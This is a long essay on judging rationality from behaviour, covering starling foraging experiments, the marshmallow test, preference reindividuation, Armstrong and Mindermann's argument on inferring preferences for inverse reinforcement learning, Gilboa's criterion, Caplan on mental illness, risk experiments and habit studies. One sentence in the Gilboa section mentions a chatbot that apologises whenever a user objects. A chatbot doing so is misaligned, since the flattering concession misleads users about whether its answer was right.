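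The researchers first tested ten starlings without decoys. Each bird chose between the larger and the quicker reward under two feeding regimes, with free food matching what it would have got from one decoy or the other. The birds preferred the larger reward overall, but the preference was significantly stronger when free food was scarce (p < 0.008).

The next experiment used two decoys and two groups of six starlings. Each bird trained with one decoy and later with the other. In one group, the researchers let the decoys affect how much the birds ate. These birds tended to prefer the larger reward more strongly after training with the small decoy, though the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The researchers gave the other group extra food so that the birds ate the same amount with either decoy, and found no sign of a shift in preference (p = 0.68).

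In those tests the birds chose only between the larger reward and the quicker one. Adding the decoy made no detectable difference in either group when the researchers compared choices from the same stage of training. When they compared choices from different stages, they found apparent violations of both regularity and the constant-ratio rule, but only in the birds whose intake had varied.

The direction of the shift also suggests that hunger was responsible. According to one psychological theory, a decoy strengthens preference for whichever option is at least as good as the decoy in every respect. The larger reward gives as much food as the slow decoy and comes sooner, while the quicker reward gives less food. So the slow decoy should have strengthened the birds' preference for the larger reward, but that preference tended to be weaker in the group with uncontrolled intake.

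Six birds are too few to show that decoys have no effect of their own, and values of 0.06 in one group and 0.68 in the other do not establish that the groups differed. The experiment without decoys is stronger evidence because it shows that a difference in feeding is enough to shift the preference.

It is less clear that hunger gave the starlings a reason to choose differently. The larger reward provided more food per minute whether or not a bird was hungry, so the better-fed birds were not choosing more wisely when they took the quicker reward. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that mistakes did less harm to these birds, since a little extra food matters less to a bird that has already eaten. The better-fed birds were also slower to start pecking, and may have paid less attention to the options. Paying less attention would be sensible when mistakes matter less, but a bird that is merely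 less attentive when full has not responded to a reason.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues think hunger may also explain earlier results from other species. In one experiment, grey jays could take one raisin from 30 centimetres inside a tube or three raisins from 70 centimetres inside another, where they presumably felt less safe. Jays that had previously chosen between one raisin and one raisin took the riskier option more often than jays that had chosen between one and three. The first group had collected about 25 raisins each and the second about 62, so the first group had more to gain from taking a risk. That could explain what looks like an effect of irrelevant past choices. Hummingbirds that preferred one flower more strongly when a decoy was present may also have been getting less energy, because they spent some of their visits on the decoy.

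Nobody had yet tested these possible explanations, and hunger can be used too flexibly. The starlings favoured the larger, later reward more when they were eating less, but other studies have found that hunger makes animals more impatient. Appealing to hunger explains little if it can be done whichever way a preference moves. Schuck-Paim and colleagues accept that hunger will not account for every inconsistency in animals.

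Predation risk might matter as well as hunger. In *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, Veit (2024) discusses a model by Houston and colleagues in which an animal must survive the winter. It chooses among equally nourishing food sources that differ in how likely the animal is to find food and how likely a predator is to find the animal. For an animal with middling reserves, the strategy with the best chance of survival involves circular choices. A biologist who saw only those choices might call them irrational.

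### Information that the birds could not use

Starlings sometimes give up food even when they know the odds. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, offered six starlings two keys. One led to food 20 per cent of the time, and a coloured light showed the bird at once whether food was coming. The other led to food 50 per cent of the time, but its lights did not predict the outcome. With either key, the bird waited ten seconds for the outcome and could not change it.

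By the end of training the birds chose the informative key 99.9 per cent of the time, giving up 60 per cent of the food they could have had. They kept choosing it when the researchers cut its chance of food to 10 per cent.

To test whether the birds had misjudged the odds, the researchers let them choose between the lights themselves. The starlings picked the light for guaranteed food over the uninformative lights more than 80 per cent of the time, and picked the light for no food only about 5 per cent of the time, so they evidently knew what each light meant. In a second experiment, some birds did not see the informative light until the ten seconds were over. The odds and the waiting time were the same as before, but these birds almost always chose the 50 per cent key.

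Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by how starlings' ancestors found food. A predator that sees its prey escape can abandon the chase, so it never spends time waiting for a meal that it knows won't come. Suppose starlings therefore leave such time out when they value an option. With the informative key they get food on a fifth of trials and count the ten-second wait only on those trials, which makes

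0.2 ÷ (0.2 × 10) = 0.1 rewards a second.

With the other key they count every wait, which gives 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05. The informative key has the higher value, and because its chance of food cancels out, lowering that chance makes no difference. When the light comes only at the end, the birds have to count every wait for both keys, and the informative key loses its advantage.

The calculation also leaves out the 25 seconds between trials. If we include them, the informative key yields 0.2 rewards in 27 seconds and the other key yields 0.5 in 35 seconds, so even a bird that could give up at once would do better with the other key. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that animals ignore this time because it is common to both options. That may be how starlings learn, but it makes their preference less obviously beneficial in the wild, where searching for prey can take a long time.

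In this case, early information makes no difference to how much the birds eat, so their choice is a bad way to get food, and the observer has not overlooked any benefit to them. The foraging account explains why they have a preference that fails in the cage, but it does not give them a reason to choose the poorer key there.

### Children and the marshmallow

In the marshmallow task, a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait until an adult comes back and get two. Most young children give in, and psychologists have usually put this down to poor self-control. In earlier studies, children who waited longer later scored higher on the SAT, the American university entrance test.

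But waiting makes sense only if the adult is likely to return soon with another marshmallow. Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, varied how much reason children had to expect this. They assigned 28 children, aged from three and a half to nearly six, evenly to a reliable or an unreliable adult. The adult first gave each child old crayons and promised better art supplies if the child waited, then gave the child a small sticker and promised better ones for waiting. The reliable adult brought what she had promised, while the unreliable adult came back both times, apologised and said there was nothing better after all.

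The same adult then offered the marshmallow and left the room for up to 15 minutes. Children with the reliable adult waited 12 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and 9 of the 14 lasted the full time. Children with the unreliable adult waited 3 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and one of the 14 lasted the full time. The children had been assigned to the groups at random, so the likely cause of the difference was what they had learned about the adult. Someone who watched only the last part of the experiment might have attributed the difference to self-control.

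The broken promises might instead have put children in a bad mood. Kidd and colleagues compared how much the children smiled and fidgeted and how contented they seemed at the start of the wait, and found no systematic difference. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions*, a later study of three- and four-year-olds, provides better evidence against this explanation. Children in its baseline group waited about 12 minutes on average. Children who had seen commitments broken waited about 9 minutes if the outcome had been bad and under 7 if it had been good. A bad mood cannot easily explain why children gave up sooner than the baseline group even when the outcome had been good.

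Trust can also make children more willing to wait. In *Does promising facilitate children’s delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?*, five- and six-year-olds did a version of the task with a partner, and they waited longer if the partner had promised to wait than if the partner had sounded unsure.

Self-control may still affect how long children wait. Five of the 14 children with the reliable adult ate the marshmallow early, and a child who had no faith in the unreliable adult could have eaten it at once instead of waiting a few minutes. Kidd and colleagues conclude only that it is premature to attribute most of the variation in waiting times to self-control. To call a particular child irrational for not waiting, we would need to know what that child expected to happen.

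### How finely to distinguish options

An observer can find some difference between any two choices. If every difference counted as relevant, no two choices would be inconsistent.

*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2020) gives an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest chooses between two pieces of fruit, and the host gets the other. The guest picks a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered a big apple and a small one, he politely takes the small one. His choices are circular if we describe the options only as fruit. They are not circular if we treat "a big apple" and "a big apple that leaves my host with a small one" as different options.

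This seems fair to the guest, but the same method works for anyone. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor called Herb, who cares only about his returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, so he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat. If we count Fiat as a different option depending on what it is up against, Herb can rank everything from best to worst:

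Fiat (against Renault) > Renault > Volkswagen > Fiat (against Volkswagen).

We could do this with any circle of preferences, so transitivity would no longer rule anything out.

John Broome's answer is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His own example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down mountaineering and stay at home. If that would be cowardly, it makes staying at home worse, and Maurice may count it as a different outcome from staying at home when the alternative is Rome. But Fiat shares earn Herb the same return whichever other shares he could have bought, so on Broome's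 principle buying them is the same outcome each time, and Herb's preferences are inconsistent.

This answer conflicts with the view, held by many decision theorists, that no preference is irrational on its own and that preferences can fail only by being inconsistent with one another. Broome's principle implies that some differences do not justify a preference, however much they matter to the person choosing. Filipović objects that it is hard to know which differences to exclude. Suppose Maurice would feel silly if he turned down the mountains and then sat at home watching a documentary about them. If feeling silly makes staying at home worse, it is not obvious why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen should be excluded.

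Other philosophers have tried to avoid judging what people care about. James Dreier would ask Maurice to imagine staying at home without being a coward and to compare that with mountaineering. If he still preferred mountaineering, his preferences would be inconsistent after all. Mamou argues that a description of the options should include everything relevant to the person from the start, so that nobody can add distinctions later to make circular preferences look consistent. But Filipović points out that Herb could pass both tests by saying that he prefers Fiat-against-Renault to Volkswagen and that the difference between the two Fiats has always mattered to him.

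Filipović would rather give up the finer distinctions and accept that transitivity is required for some kinds of decision but not others. This could let us fault Herb and excuse Maurice. But we would still have to say which kinds of decision require it, and that seems no easier than saying which differences matter.

If Herb really cares only about returns, as he says, his hatred of Fiat is irrelevant by his own standard, and we do not need to decide whether it is reasonable. He might reply that Italian shares do worse when German ones are available. Then his preferences may fit his beliefs, but that belief is absurd, so we can still fault him for ignoring the evidence.

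Experimenters can often check whether a supposed difference affects a choice by holding it fixed. Schuck-Paim and colleagues did this by equalising the starlings' food, and Vasconcelos and colleagues did it by making the information arrive at the same time for both keys. We could test Sen's guest by offering him the same pairs of fruit when nobody else will get the piece he leaves. If he now takes the big apple over the small one, politeness probably explains his earlier choice. If he still takes the small one, we need another explanation.

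This method doesn't work for Herb's supposed difference, which we cannot hold fixed because changing the options Fiat is compared with changes the choice itself. An experiment can also show that a chooser responds to a factor without showing that the factor is relevant. If the starlings' preferences had shifted with the colours of the keys instead of with how much the birds had eaten, holding the colours fixed would also have removed the shift, but nobody would have concluded that the birds had a good reason for it.

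## Telling a mistake from an unusual aim

A man who loses every game of chess may be trying to win and playing badly. He may also be losing on purpose, perhaps to flatter his opponent, or following a fixed rule for moving his pieces without caring how the game ends. His moves could be the same in all three cases, but he is making mistakes only if he is trying to win.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the joint product of two things that an observer cannot see. A reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation according to how much the agent wants it. A planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the policy, π, which is what the agent does in each situation:

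p(R) = π.

Suppose that in one position the man can capture his opponent's queen, trade pawns or leave his own queen undefended, and he leaves his queen undefended. At least four pairs of reward and planner fit this:

| What he wants | Capture queen | Trade pawns | Leave own queen | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To win | 1 | 0 | −1 | Makes the move with the lowest value |
| To lose | −1 | 0 | 1 | Makes the move with the highest value |
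| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Leaves his queen, whatever the values |
| To leave his queen undefended | 0 | 0 | 1 | Makes the move with the highest value |

A real beginner would have a more complicated planner. He might look one move ahead and forget about bishops. But the same trick works for any behaviour and any reward, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. So we cannot rule out any aim from the man's moves alone.

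Watching him for longer does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the man would do in every situation. That would include what he would say if asked what he wanted, and he might lie if he were losing on purpose.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Their argument runs as follows:

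1. Take the simplest pair that produces the man's behaviour.
2. A short extra instruction applies the planner to the reward, which gives his policy.
3. Another short instruction turns the policy back into a pair. For example, it can combine a planner that always follows this policy with a reward of zero for everything. Or it can combine a planner that picks the highest-valued move with a reward of 1 for whatever the man does and 0 for anything else.
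4. These artificial pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair.

A similar argument covers the man who wants to lose. Define −p as the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

If you reverse both a player's aim and the planner that chooses moves to achieve it, every move stays the same. The reversal adds only two minus signs to a program that describes the player, which makes it very little longer. "He wants to win and plays terribly" is therefore about as simple an explanation as "he wants to lose and is brilliant at it".

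The argument assumes a programming language in which these instructions are short. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair was a single symbol, but they would already have to know the true pair. The proof also does not show that the true pair is much more complicated than the artificial ones, though Armstrong and Mindermann give informal reasons for thinking so. A full account of someone's biases would have to include many details, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgements of what is irrational also vary between cultures, and even one person's judgements may change.

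This part of the argument is easier to dispute. If the man's brain contains a goal and a method for choosing moves, the shortest description of his moves may be the one that states the goal and the method. The true pair would then have a shorter description than the artificial ones, but the difference would be small, and using another equally sensible programming language might reverse it.

Someone who wants to help the chess player needs to know which result he is hoping for. Armstrong and Mindermann are concerned with machines that learn what people want by watching them, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. If such a machine inferred that the man wanted to lose, it would help him lose. One might also object that the argument proves too much, since we could replace the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe with a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens.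 But a physicist who only wants to predict what happens loses nothing by this.

### Assumptions that break the tie

The usual remedy is to assume that people are roughly rational. Many researchers suppose that someone chooses an action with a probability that rises with its value, often in proportion to exp(value). This rules out a planner that always makes the worst move. But it allows only for random slips, and people also make systematic errors. If the chess player never notices bishops on the far side of the board, he will repeatedly lose knights to them, and the observer will conclude that he wants to lose knights. Researchers can add particular biases to the model, but they have to decide which ones.

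Other remedies change the measure of simplicity. One remedy is to penalise slow programs, since a planner that compares every possible move with the man's policy has to run that policy many times. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a short piece of code can avoid the repetition, and that the planner that ignores rewards is no slower than the policy itself. Another remedy is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the artificial pairs described above, but not others that divide the complexity more evenly.

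Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what agents are likely to want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which they call normative assumptions. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. One can be the principle of charity, which presumes that people mostly act in ways that serve their aims. An interpreter who accepts it will not suppose that the chess player wants to win but always picks the worst move.

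Evidence from inside the agent may help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were even stronger. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will win.

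If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. It might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance was above a half, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. We could infer her aim from the code only if the part labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and brains have no such labels. If Alice were human, we could watch what she did when she already knew Bob's cards, but interpreting that would again require assumptions about how people pursue their aims.

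### Whether the agent would want to change

We could also explain the behaviour to the agent and see how they react. *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa, 2014) defends a criterion of this kind, which Gilboa developed with David Schmeidler. Under this criterion, behaviour is irrational for someone if an analysis of it makes them uneasy or embarrassed. The analysis must use only facts they had at the time, and they must have been able to carry it out themselves.

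Gilboa illustrates the last condition with chess. If the rules ensure that every game ends, either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw. Pure logic determines which is true, but Gilboa notes that there is no practicable way to work it out, so few people are embarrassed that they do not play perfectly. He has also seen framing effects in many of his classes, where people choose differently because the same options are described in different words, and no student has ever tried to defend doing so. By his criterion, framing effects are probably irrational for most people, but imperfect chess is not.

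This would help with the man who leaves his queen undefended. If he was trying to win, he should wince when someone points out a threat he could easily have seen, but if he was trying to lose, he has nothing to regret. The observer has to assume his reaction is honest, though, and a hustler losing on purpose to raise the stakes will wince too.

The criterion gives odd results for stubborn people. Suppose the man wants to win but thinks that an undefended queen brings luck. He listens to the explanation, isn't embarrassed, and leaves his queen undefended again in the next game. By Gilboa's criterion, his play is rational for him. Gilboa accepts a similar consequence, that if two people break the same rule and only the brighter one sees its point, only she counts as irrational. He defends the criterion as useful because it helps decide how to respond when people break a rule. If they are embarrassed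 to learn that they have broken it, it is worth teaching them the rule. If they aren't, economists should change their theories to describe what people actually do.

That is a sensible way to decide what to teach, but it does not show that the stubborn player has made no mistake, since he wants to win and keeps giving away his queen. We could count his reaction as evidence only if he has understood the analysis, and we should not require him to agree with it to prove that he has. We could, for instance, ask him to predict his opponent's reply.

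Someone who is easily persuaded causes the opposite problem. One friend convinces her that she was wrong to turn down a bet, and an hour later another convinces her that she was right. Gilboa calls a decision subjectively rational if nobody can convince the person that it is wrong, and objectively rational if someone can convince her that it is right. He says that objective rationality should imply subjective rationality. But all her decisions are objectively rational without being subjectively rational, because she can be convinced that any of them is right and also that it is wrong.

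Such people do exist. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between gambles and then argued for one of the answers, and some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational. To apply Gilboa's criterion fairly, we would have to argue both sides and check whether the person still held the same view a week later. We would have to do the same with computer programs, which Gilboa allows as decision-makers if they can converse and express embarrassment. If a chatbot apologises whenever a user objects, its apology is not evidence that its answer was wrong.

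### Incentives and mental illness

The economist Bryan Caplan looks at what people do when the stakes change. In *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), he builds on the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz's work to argue that most mental illnesses are best understood as extreme preferences. He wrote on Econlib (2018) that physical illness is about what people are able to do, while mental illness is about what they want to do.

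Caplan's test is to change someone's incentives, in the extreme case by putting a gun to his head. A paralysed man still won't walk, but if a heavy drinker puts down his glass, he was able to do so all along and preferred not to. Caplan suggests that perhaps 95 per cent of alcoholics simply value drink more than family. He applies the same approach to personality disorders and even to delusions and hallucinations.

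Evidence that mental illnesses have genetic causes or respond to drugs does not refute Caplan. He points out that genes also influence religion and extraversion, and that drugs can make people less extraverted as well as less schizophrenic. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander concedes in Slate Star Codex's *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015) that neurobiology alone cannot prove Caplan wrong. A difference in someone's brain might affect what he wants or how well he pursues it, and a scan does not show which.

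Alexander instead attacks the distinction between preferences and constraints, using the example of Alice, who has always had trouble concentrating. She might force herself through an afternoon's work for a large enough reward, so Caplan's test would classify her trouble as a preference. But a man with flu might also get out of bed for a large enough reward, and nobody thinks flu is a preference for lying down. Both can do more than they usually do, but it is harder for them than for other people. The test detects only constraints that no incentive can overcome, and many physical illnesses don't impose such constraints. Being at gunpoint may also change what a person can do, since fear can sharpen attention for a few minutes.

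The test can show that someone could have acted differently without showing what he wants. Suppose Hugh values an evening's drinking at 40 and counts the harm to his family the next day as a loss of 30. He drinks, because 40 − 30 = 10. Neil values the drinking at only 10 and counts the harm as the same loss of 30, but in the evening he gives anything that happens tomorrow a quarter of its value. He drinks too, because 10 − 30/4 = 2.5. Both stop if someone threatens them with an immediate loss of 1,000.

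Caplan's description fits Hugh, who values drink more than his family's welfare. Neil values his family's welfare more but is short-sighted. We could tell them apart by asking each in the morning whether he wants to drink that evening. The evening and the next day both lie ahead then, and Neil discounts them equally, so he would rather stay sober and might ask his wife to hide the bottle. Hugh would still want to drink, so he would not ask for this.

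This still assumes that Neil's view in the morning is the one that counts. Caplan could reply that Neil just wants different things at different times of day. A comment on Caplan's blog, Bet On It, describes a similar conflict in a smoker who wants a cigarette and also wants not to want it. At gunpoint he would easily act on the second wish, but on an ordinary day he gives in to the craving. If we look only at what he does, we will say that he prefers to smoke, but giving weight to his wish to be free of the craving lets us say that smoking defeats one of his own aims.

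Delusions fit the test less well. A threat may stop a man from saying that his neighbours are spying on him, but he may go on believing it, because the threat gives him no evidence about them.

### Lotteries without risk

Experimenters can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing a task in which they already know what people want. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) uses this method to study attitudes to risk.

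People often pay more than the average payout for a small chance of a gain and less than the average payout for a large chance. Similarly, they often pay more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of a loss and less than the average loss to avoid a large chance. They also tend to give losses more weight than gains of the same size, which economists call loss aversion. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes these patterns. Someone who pays $5 for a 10 per cent chance of $25 is paying twice the average payout, but that may not be a mistake, because she may enjoy the gamble.

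In one task, Oprea showed people 100 boxes, ten of which held $25 each while the rest were empty. In the lottery version, a participant received the contents of one box picked at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, the participant received the average amount in all the boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. A mirror involves no risk to like or dislike, so anyone who wants more money and values the mirror at anything but $2.50 has made a mistake.

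In the main experiment, 184 people valued both mirrors and lotteries, and they misvalued the two in much the same way. The pattern of over- and undervaluing was on average 97 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80 per cent as strong. People who showed these patterns strongly in one tended to show them strongly in the other (correlation 0.62). If the patterns came from a taste for or against risk, we would expect people to show them in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14 per cent of participants did. Oprea concluded that many apparent attitudes to risk are largely mistakes people make because lotteries are hard to value.

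Students who could earn five times as much made smaller errors. Among them, the pattern of over- and undervaluing was 82 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54 per cent as strong. Using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so difficult arithmetic was probably not the main cause.

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and concluded that the experiment had confused participants. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that 75 per cent of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Most of those who made no errors valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Of all participants, 21 per cent gave incoherent answers, such as valuing ten boxes of $25 above 90 boxes of $25. In earlier studies of lotteries, the figure was about 3 per cent.

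Simonsohn also points out that careless answers can look like prospect theory. Someone who picks at random from a scale between $0 and $25 will answer $12.50 on average. That is $10 too much for the ten boxes and $10 too little for the 90 boxes. Careless people will make these errors with both lotteries and mirrors, which could also explain the correlation.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the comprehension questions were meant to teach participants the rules. Participants had to correct each error before moving on, and their error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half as they went. He also objects to his critics' use of the median. Among participants who made no errors on the questions, the median valuation of a mirror was about right, but the mean was still wrong in the direction that prospect theory predicts, and the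 correlation between mirrors and lotteries remained. Participants who made more errors on the questions also misvalued lotteries more, which would be strange if their only problem was mistaking mirrors for lotteries.

That last point is a good reply to the charge that people mixed up the two tasks, but not to the charge of carelessness, because careless people would do worse at both. The mean doesn't rule out carelessness either, since a minority of random answers would shift it in the same direction. Oprea can reply that careless valuation is part of what he means by a response to complexity. But the rate of incoherent answers suggests that people usually aren't as careless in other experiments on risk.

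A larger set of experiments, with more than 4,000 participants, supports the critics. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose between two options, so random answers would not favour either one. Participants also filled in a table of each option's odds and payments, to check whether they understood it. In the basic risky tasks, they chose the safer option 74 per cent of the time, although it had the higher average payout in only half of the tasks. Among people who understood the tasks, this caution remained strong in the risky versions but was much weaker in the riskless ones. The experiments covered general caution and one other pattern, not all the patterns Oprea studied, but the results make it hard to dismiss caution about risk as a failure to work out averages.

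Participants often reported low confidence in a choice because they did not know whether it would turn out well, not because they thought they had chosen badly. This is a problem for using people's own doubts as a sign of error, as Gilboa's criterion does, because someone can be uneasy about a sensible gamble.

The dispute is partly about the word "preference". Oprea uses it for what would be good for a person by her own standards, while economists often use it for whatever she chooses. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, argues that Oprea's results therefore do not count against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that the choices they described were rational, and they expected similar patterns where there was no risk. A person's choices can consistently reflect an attitude to risk that is nonetheless a mistake.

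A pattern that appears only when there is risk may be a mistake rather than a taste. Someone may overvalue a 10 per cent chance because she enjoys long shots, or because 10 per cent feels like more than it is. Suppose a financial adviser's client turns down an investment with a good average return. He can show her the possible results and how often to expect each. If she then changes her mind, she had probably misjudged the odds. If she understands the figures and still prefers the safe option, he has good reason to treat her caution as a taste.

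## Habit as a non-rational explanation

A client who turns down a good investment may dislike risk or may have misjudged the odds, but either way she is trying to do well with her money. A driver who turns towards his office on a Saturday while thinking about something else may be acting out of habit, without trying to reach the office. If so, an observer who infers his goal from the turn will get it wrong.

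A habit is a response that a familiar cue triggers because of past repetition, largely regardless of how valuable its result is now. *Explaining Actions With Habits* (2006) gives examples such as putting the kettle on in the morning, or missing a turning because one always carries straight on. We can explain these acts by a pattern that has become automatic, without mentioning anything the person hoped to gain.

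### How a cue takes over

Habits usually begin with an aim. A man in a new job takes the second left because it leads to the office. Each time the turn gets him there, the link in his memory between the junction and the turn grows stronger. Eventually seeing the junction is enough to bring the turn to mind, and he makes it without thinking about where it leads. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue from a wide range of evidence that cues trigger habits directly, without first activating a goal. The cue can be a place, a time of day or the previous step in a sequence.

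In one experiment by Neal and others, habitual runners saw words for the places where they ran, such as "gym" or "forest", too briefly to be aware of them. This brought running to mind more readily. Showing them their own goals for running just as briefly did not.

Frequent repetition does not prove that something is a habit. A man who has done the crossword every morning for ten years may do it each time because he expects to enjoy it. People can also have a habit and not act on it, as when a driver starts to signal for his usual turning, remembers a dentist appointment and goes straight on. We therefore need to distinguish habit from habitual behaviour, as Gardner (2024) does in *What is habit and how can it be used*.

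Outcome devaluation tests for habit by making the result of a response worthless and checking whether the response continues. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the original version, which Adams and Dickinson developed for rats. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then let them eat pellets until they are full, or make them ill after eating some, and return them to the lever. A rat that was pressing to get pellets should now press less. Rats with moderate training do press less, but rats with much longer training keep pressing.

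The lever delivers no pellets during the test. If it did, even a rat pressing from habit could learn to stop by eating the now unpleasant pellets. Without them, a rat will press less because the food has lost its value only if it remembers what pressing used to produce and no longer wants it.

### Stale popcorn

Neal and Wood, with two colleagues, ran a version of this test in a campus cinema and published the results in 2011. They gave each of 98 people a box of popcorn, either an hour old or a week old, and showed them 15 minutes of film trailers. Another 60 people got fresh or stale popcorn while they watched music videos in a meeting room. Afterwards, people rated the popcorn and said how often they ate it at the cinema.

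In the cinema, people with a strong popcorn habit ate about 63 per cent of the box whether it was fresh or stale, although they disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did. In the meeting room, people with an equally strong habit ate about half as much stale popcorn as fresh. The researchers estimated how much less of the box people ate when the popcorn was stale:

| Popcorn habit | In the cinema | In the meeting room |
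|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 percentage points | 11 percentage points |
| Moderate | 20 percentage points | 17 percentage points |
| Strong | 10 percentage points | 23 percentage points |

The researchers treat the 10-point gap for strong-habit eaters in the cinema as no difference, because it could easily be due to chance. But its margin of error also includes the meeting room's 23 points. The pattern across the whole table is better evidence. In the cinema, staleness mattered less to people with stronger habits, while in the meeting room it mattered more to them. This reversal was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.043).

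Alternatively, regular popcorn eaters may like having popcorn at a film as part of the outing, however it tastes. Eating stale popcorn there would then still have some value to them, but they would not have this reason to eat it in a meeting room.

The researchers' second study helps to test this. They gave 89 people in a cinema popcorn in boxes with a handle that kept one hand occupied. People with strong habits who ate with their usual hand ate at least as much stale popcorn as fresh. Those who had to use the other hand ate about 13 percentage points less of the box when the popcorn was stale. A fondness for the ritual doesn't explain why staleness now mattered, because they were still eating popcorn at a film, but using the other hand does interfere with an automatic movement.

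This second result is weaker than it looks, because the 13-point difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.063). Eating with the non-dominant hand also takes more effort, and people may make that effort only for popcorn they like. But effort can't explain the first study's result, because people in both rooms could eat however they wanted.

### Still wanting the reward

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that long training creates habits in people as it does in rats. In the study, 31 people pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, with a different pattern on the screen for each. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more. Those who had trained for one day now pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

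De Wit and colleagues tried to reproduce this in five experiments, two of them close copies of Tricomi's, but never found that longer training produced more habitual behaviour than shorter training. In one of the copies, people in the three-day group each pressed about 8,600 times during training, and those in the one-day group about 1,900 times, but both groups then cut back on the unwanted snack to a similar extent. In each copy, the data were about four times as likely if the length of training had no effect as if it had one, which is only moderate evidence.

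The instructions may have made a difference. De Wit's participants were reminded every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more snacks. Tricomi's participants were told this only on the first day, so the one-day group had just heard it when the test began, but the three-day group had heard it two days earlier. De Wit and colleagues suspect that this is a minor detail. If it isn't, some of Tricomi's participants may have kept pressing because they forgot they were allowed to stop, rather than out of habit.

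Later replications led by Pool and by Gera also found no training effect. Most participants did not adjust their pressing when a snack lost its value, whether they had trained for one day or three. Both teams therefore proposed a different explanation, that the task creates habits within a day and so leaves little room for further training to strengthen them.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think that many of these people were still pursuing the reward. Someone who is full may keep pressing keys for reasons other than habit. She may want to take the snack home for later, think that the experimenter wants a high score, or be bored.

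They therefore used money instead of food. Their 107 students earned diamonds and gold bars worth up to €15 in total. Of these students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. They then told the students in a message that one of the two rewards would now reduce their earnings, which gave the students a much clearer reason to stop working for that reward than a full stomach does.

Both groups pressed far less for the reward that now cost them money, and longer training did not make this drop smaller. A statistical method sorted the students into 71 who clearly adjusted and 36 who adjusted less. Of the 52 students trained for three days, 40 clearly adjusted, compared with only 31 of the 55 trained for one day. This is the opposite of what one would expect if training built habits that showed up in this test. The label for the other 36 was also doubtful, because some of them never pressed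 for the losing reward during the test. Their behaviour hardly changed because they had pressed so little beforehand.

Students who rated the losing reward as less unpleasant tended to change their behaviour less (correlation 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's experiments. People tended to cut back more when a snack had lost more of its appeal, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28.

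These correlations are too weak to show that nearly everyone who kept pressing still wanted the snack. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also accept that ideally they would have run a comparison group with food. Telling people they will lose money may make them stop and think, so some students may have formed a habit in a day, as Pool and Gera suppose, and overridden it. People who are merely full have less reason to override a habit, since an extra snack does them no harm. So the experiment undermines Pool and Gera's evidence without refuting their claim. To call someone's pressing a habit, they need to show that this particular person no longer wanted what she was pressing for.

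### Habits that people can override

Habits are easier to detect when people have to hurry. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López et al., 2025) describes work by Hardwick and others in which people practised responses to pictures and then had to change some of them. Those with more practice made more habitual errors, but only when they had between 300 and 600 milliseconds to prepare. With more time, they gave the new response, so training had evidently strengthened a habit that they could still override.

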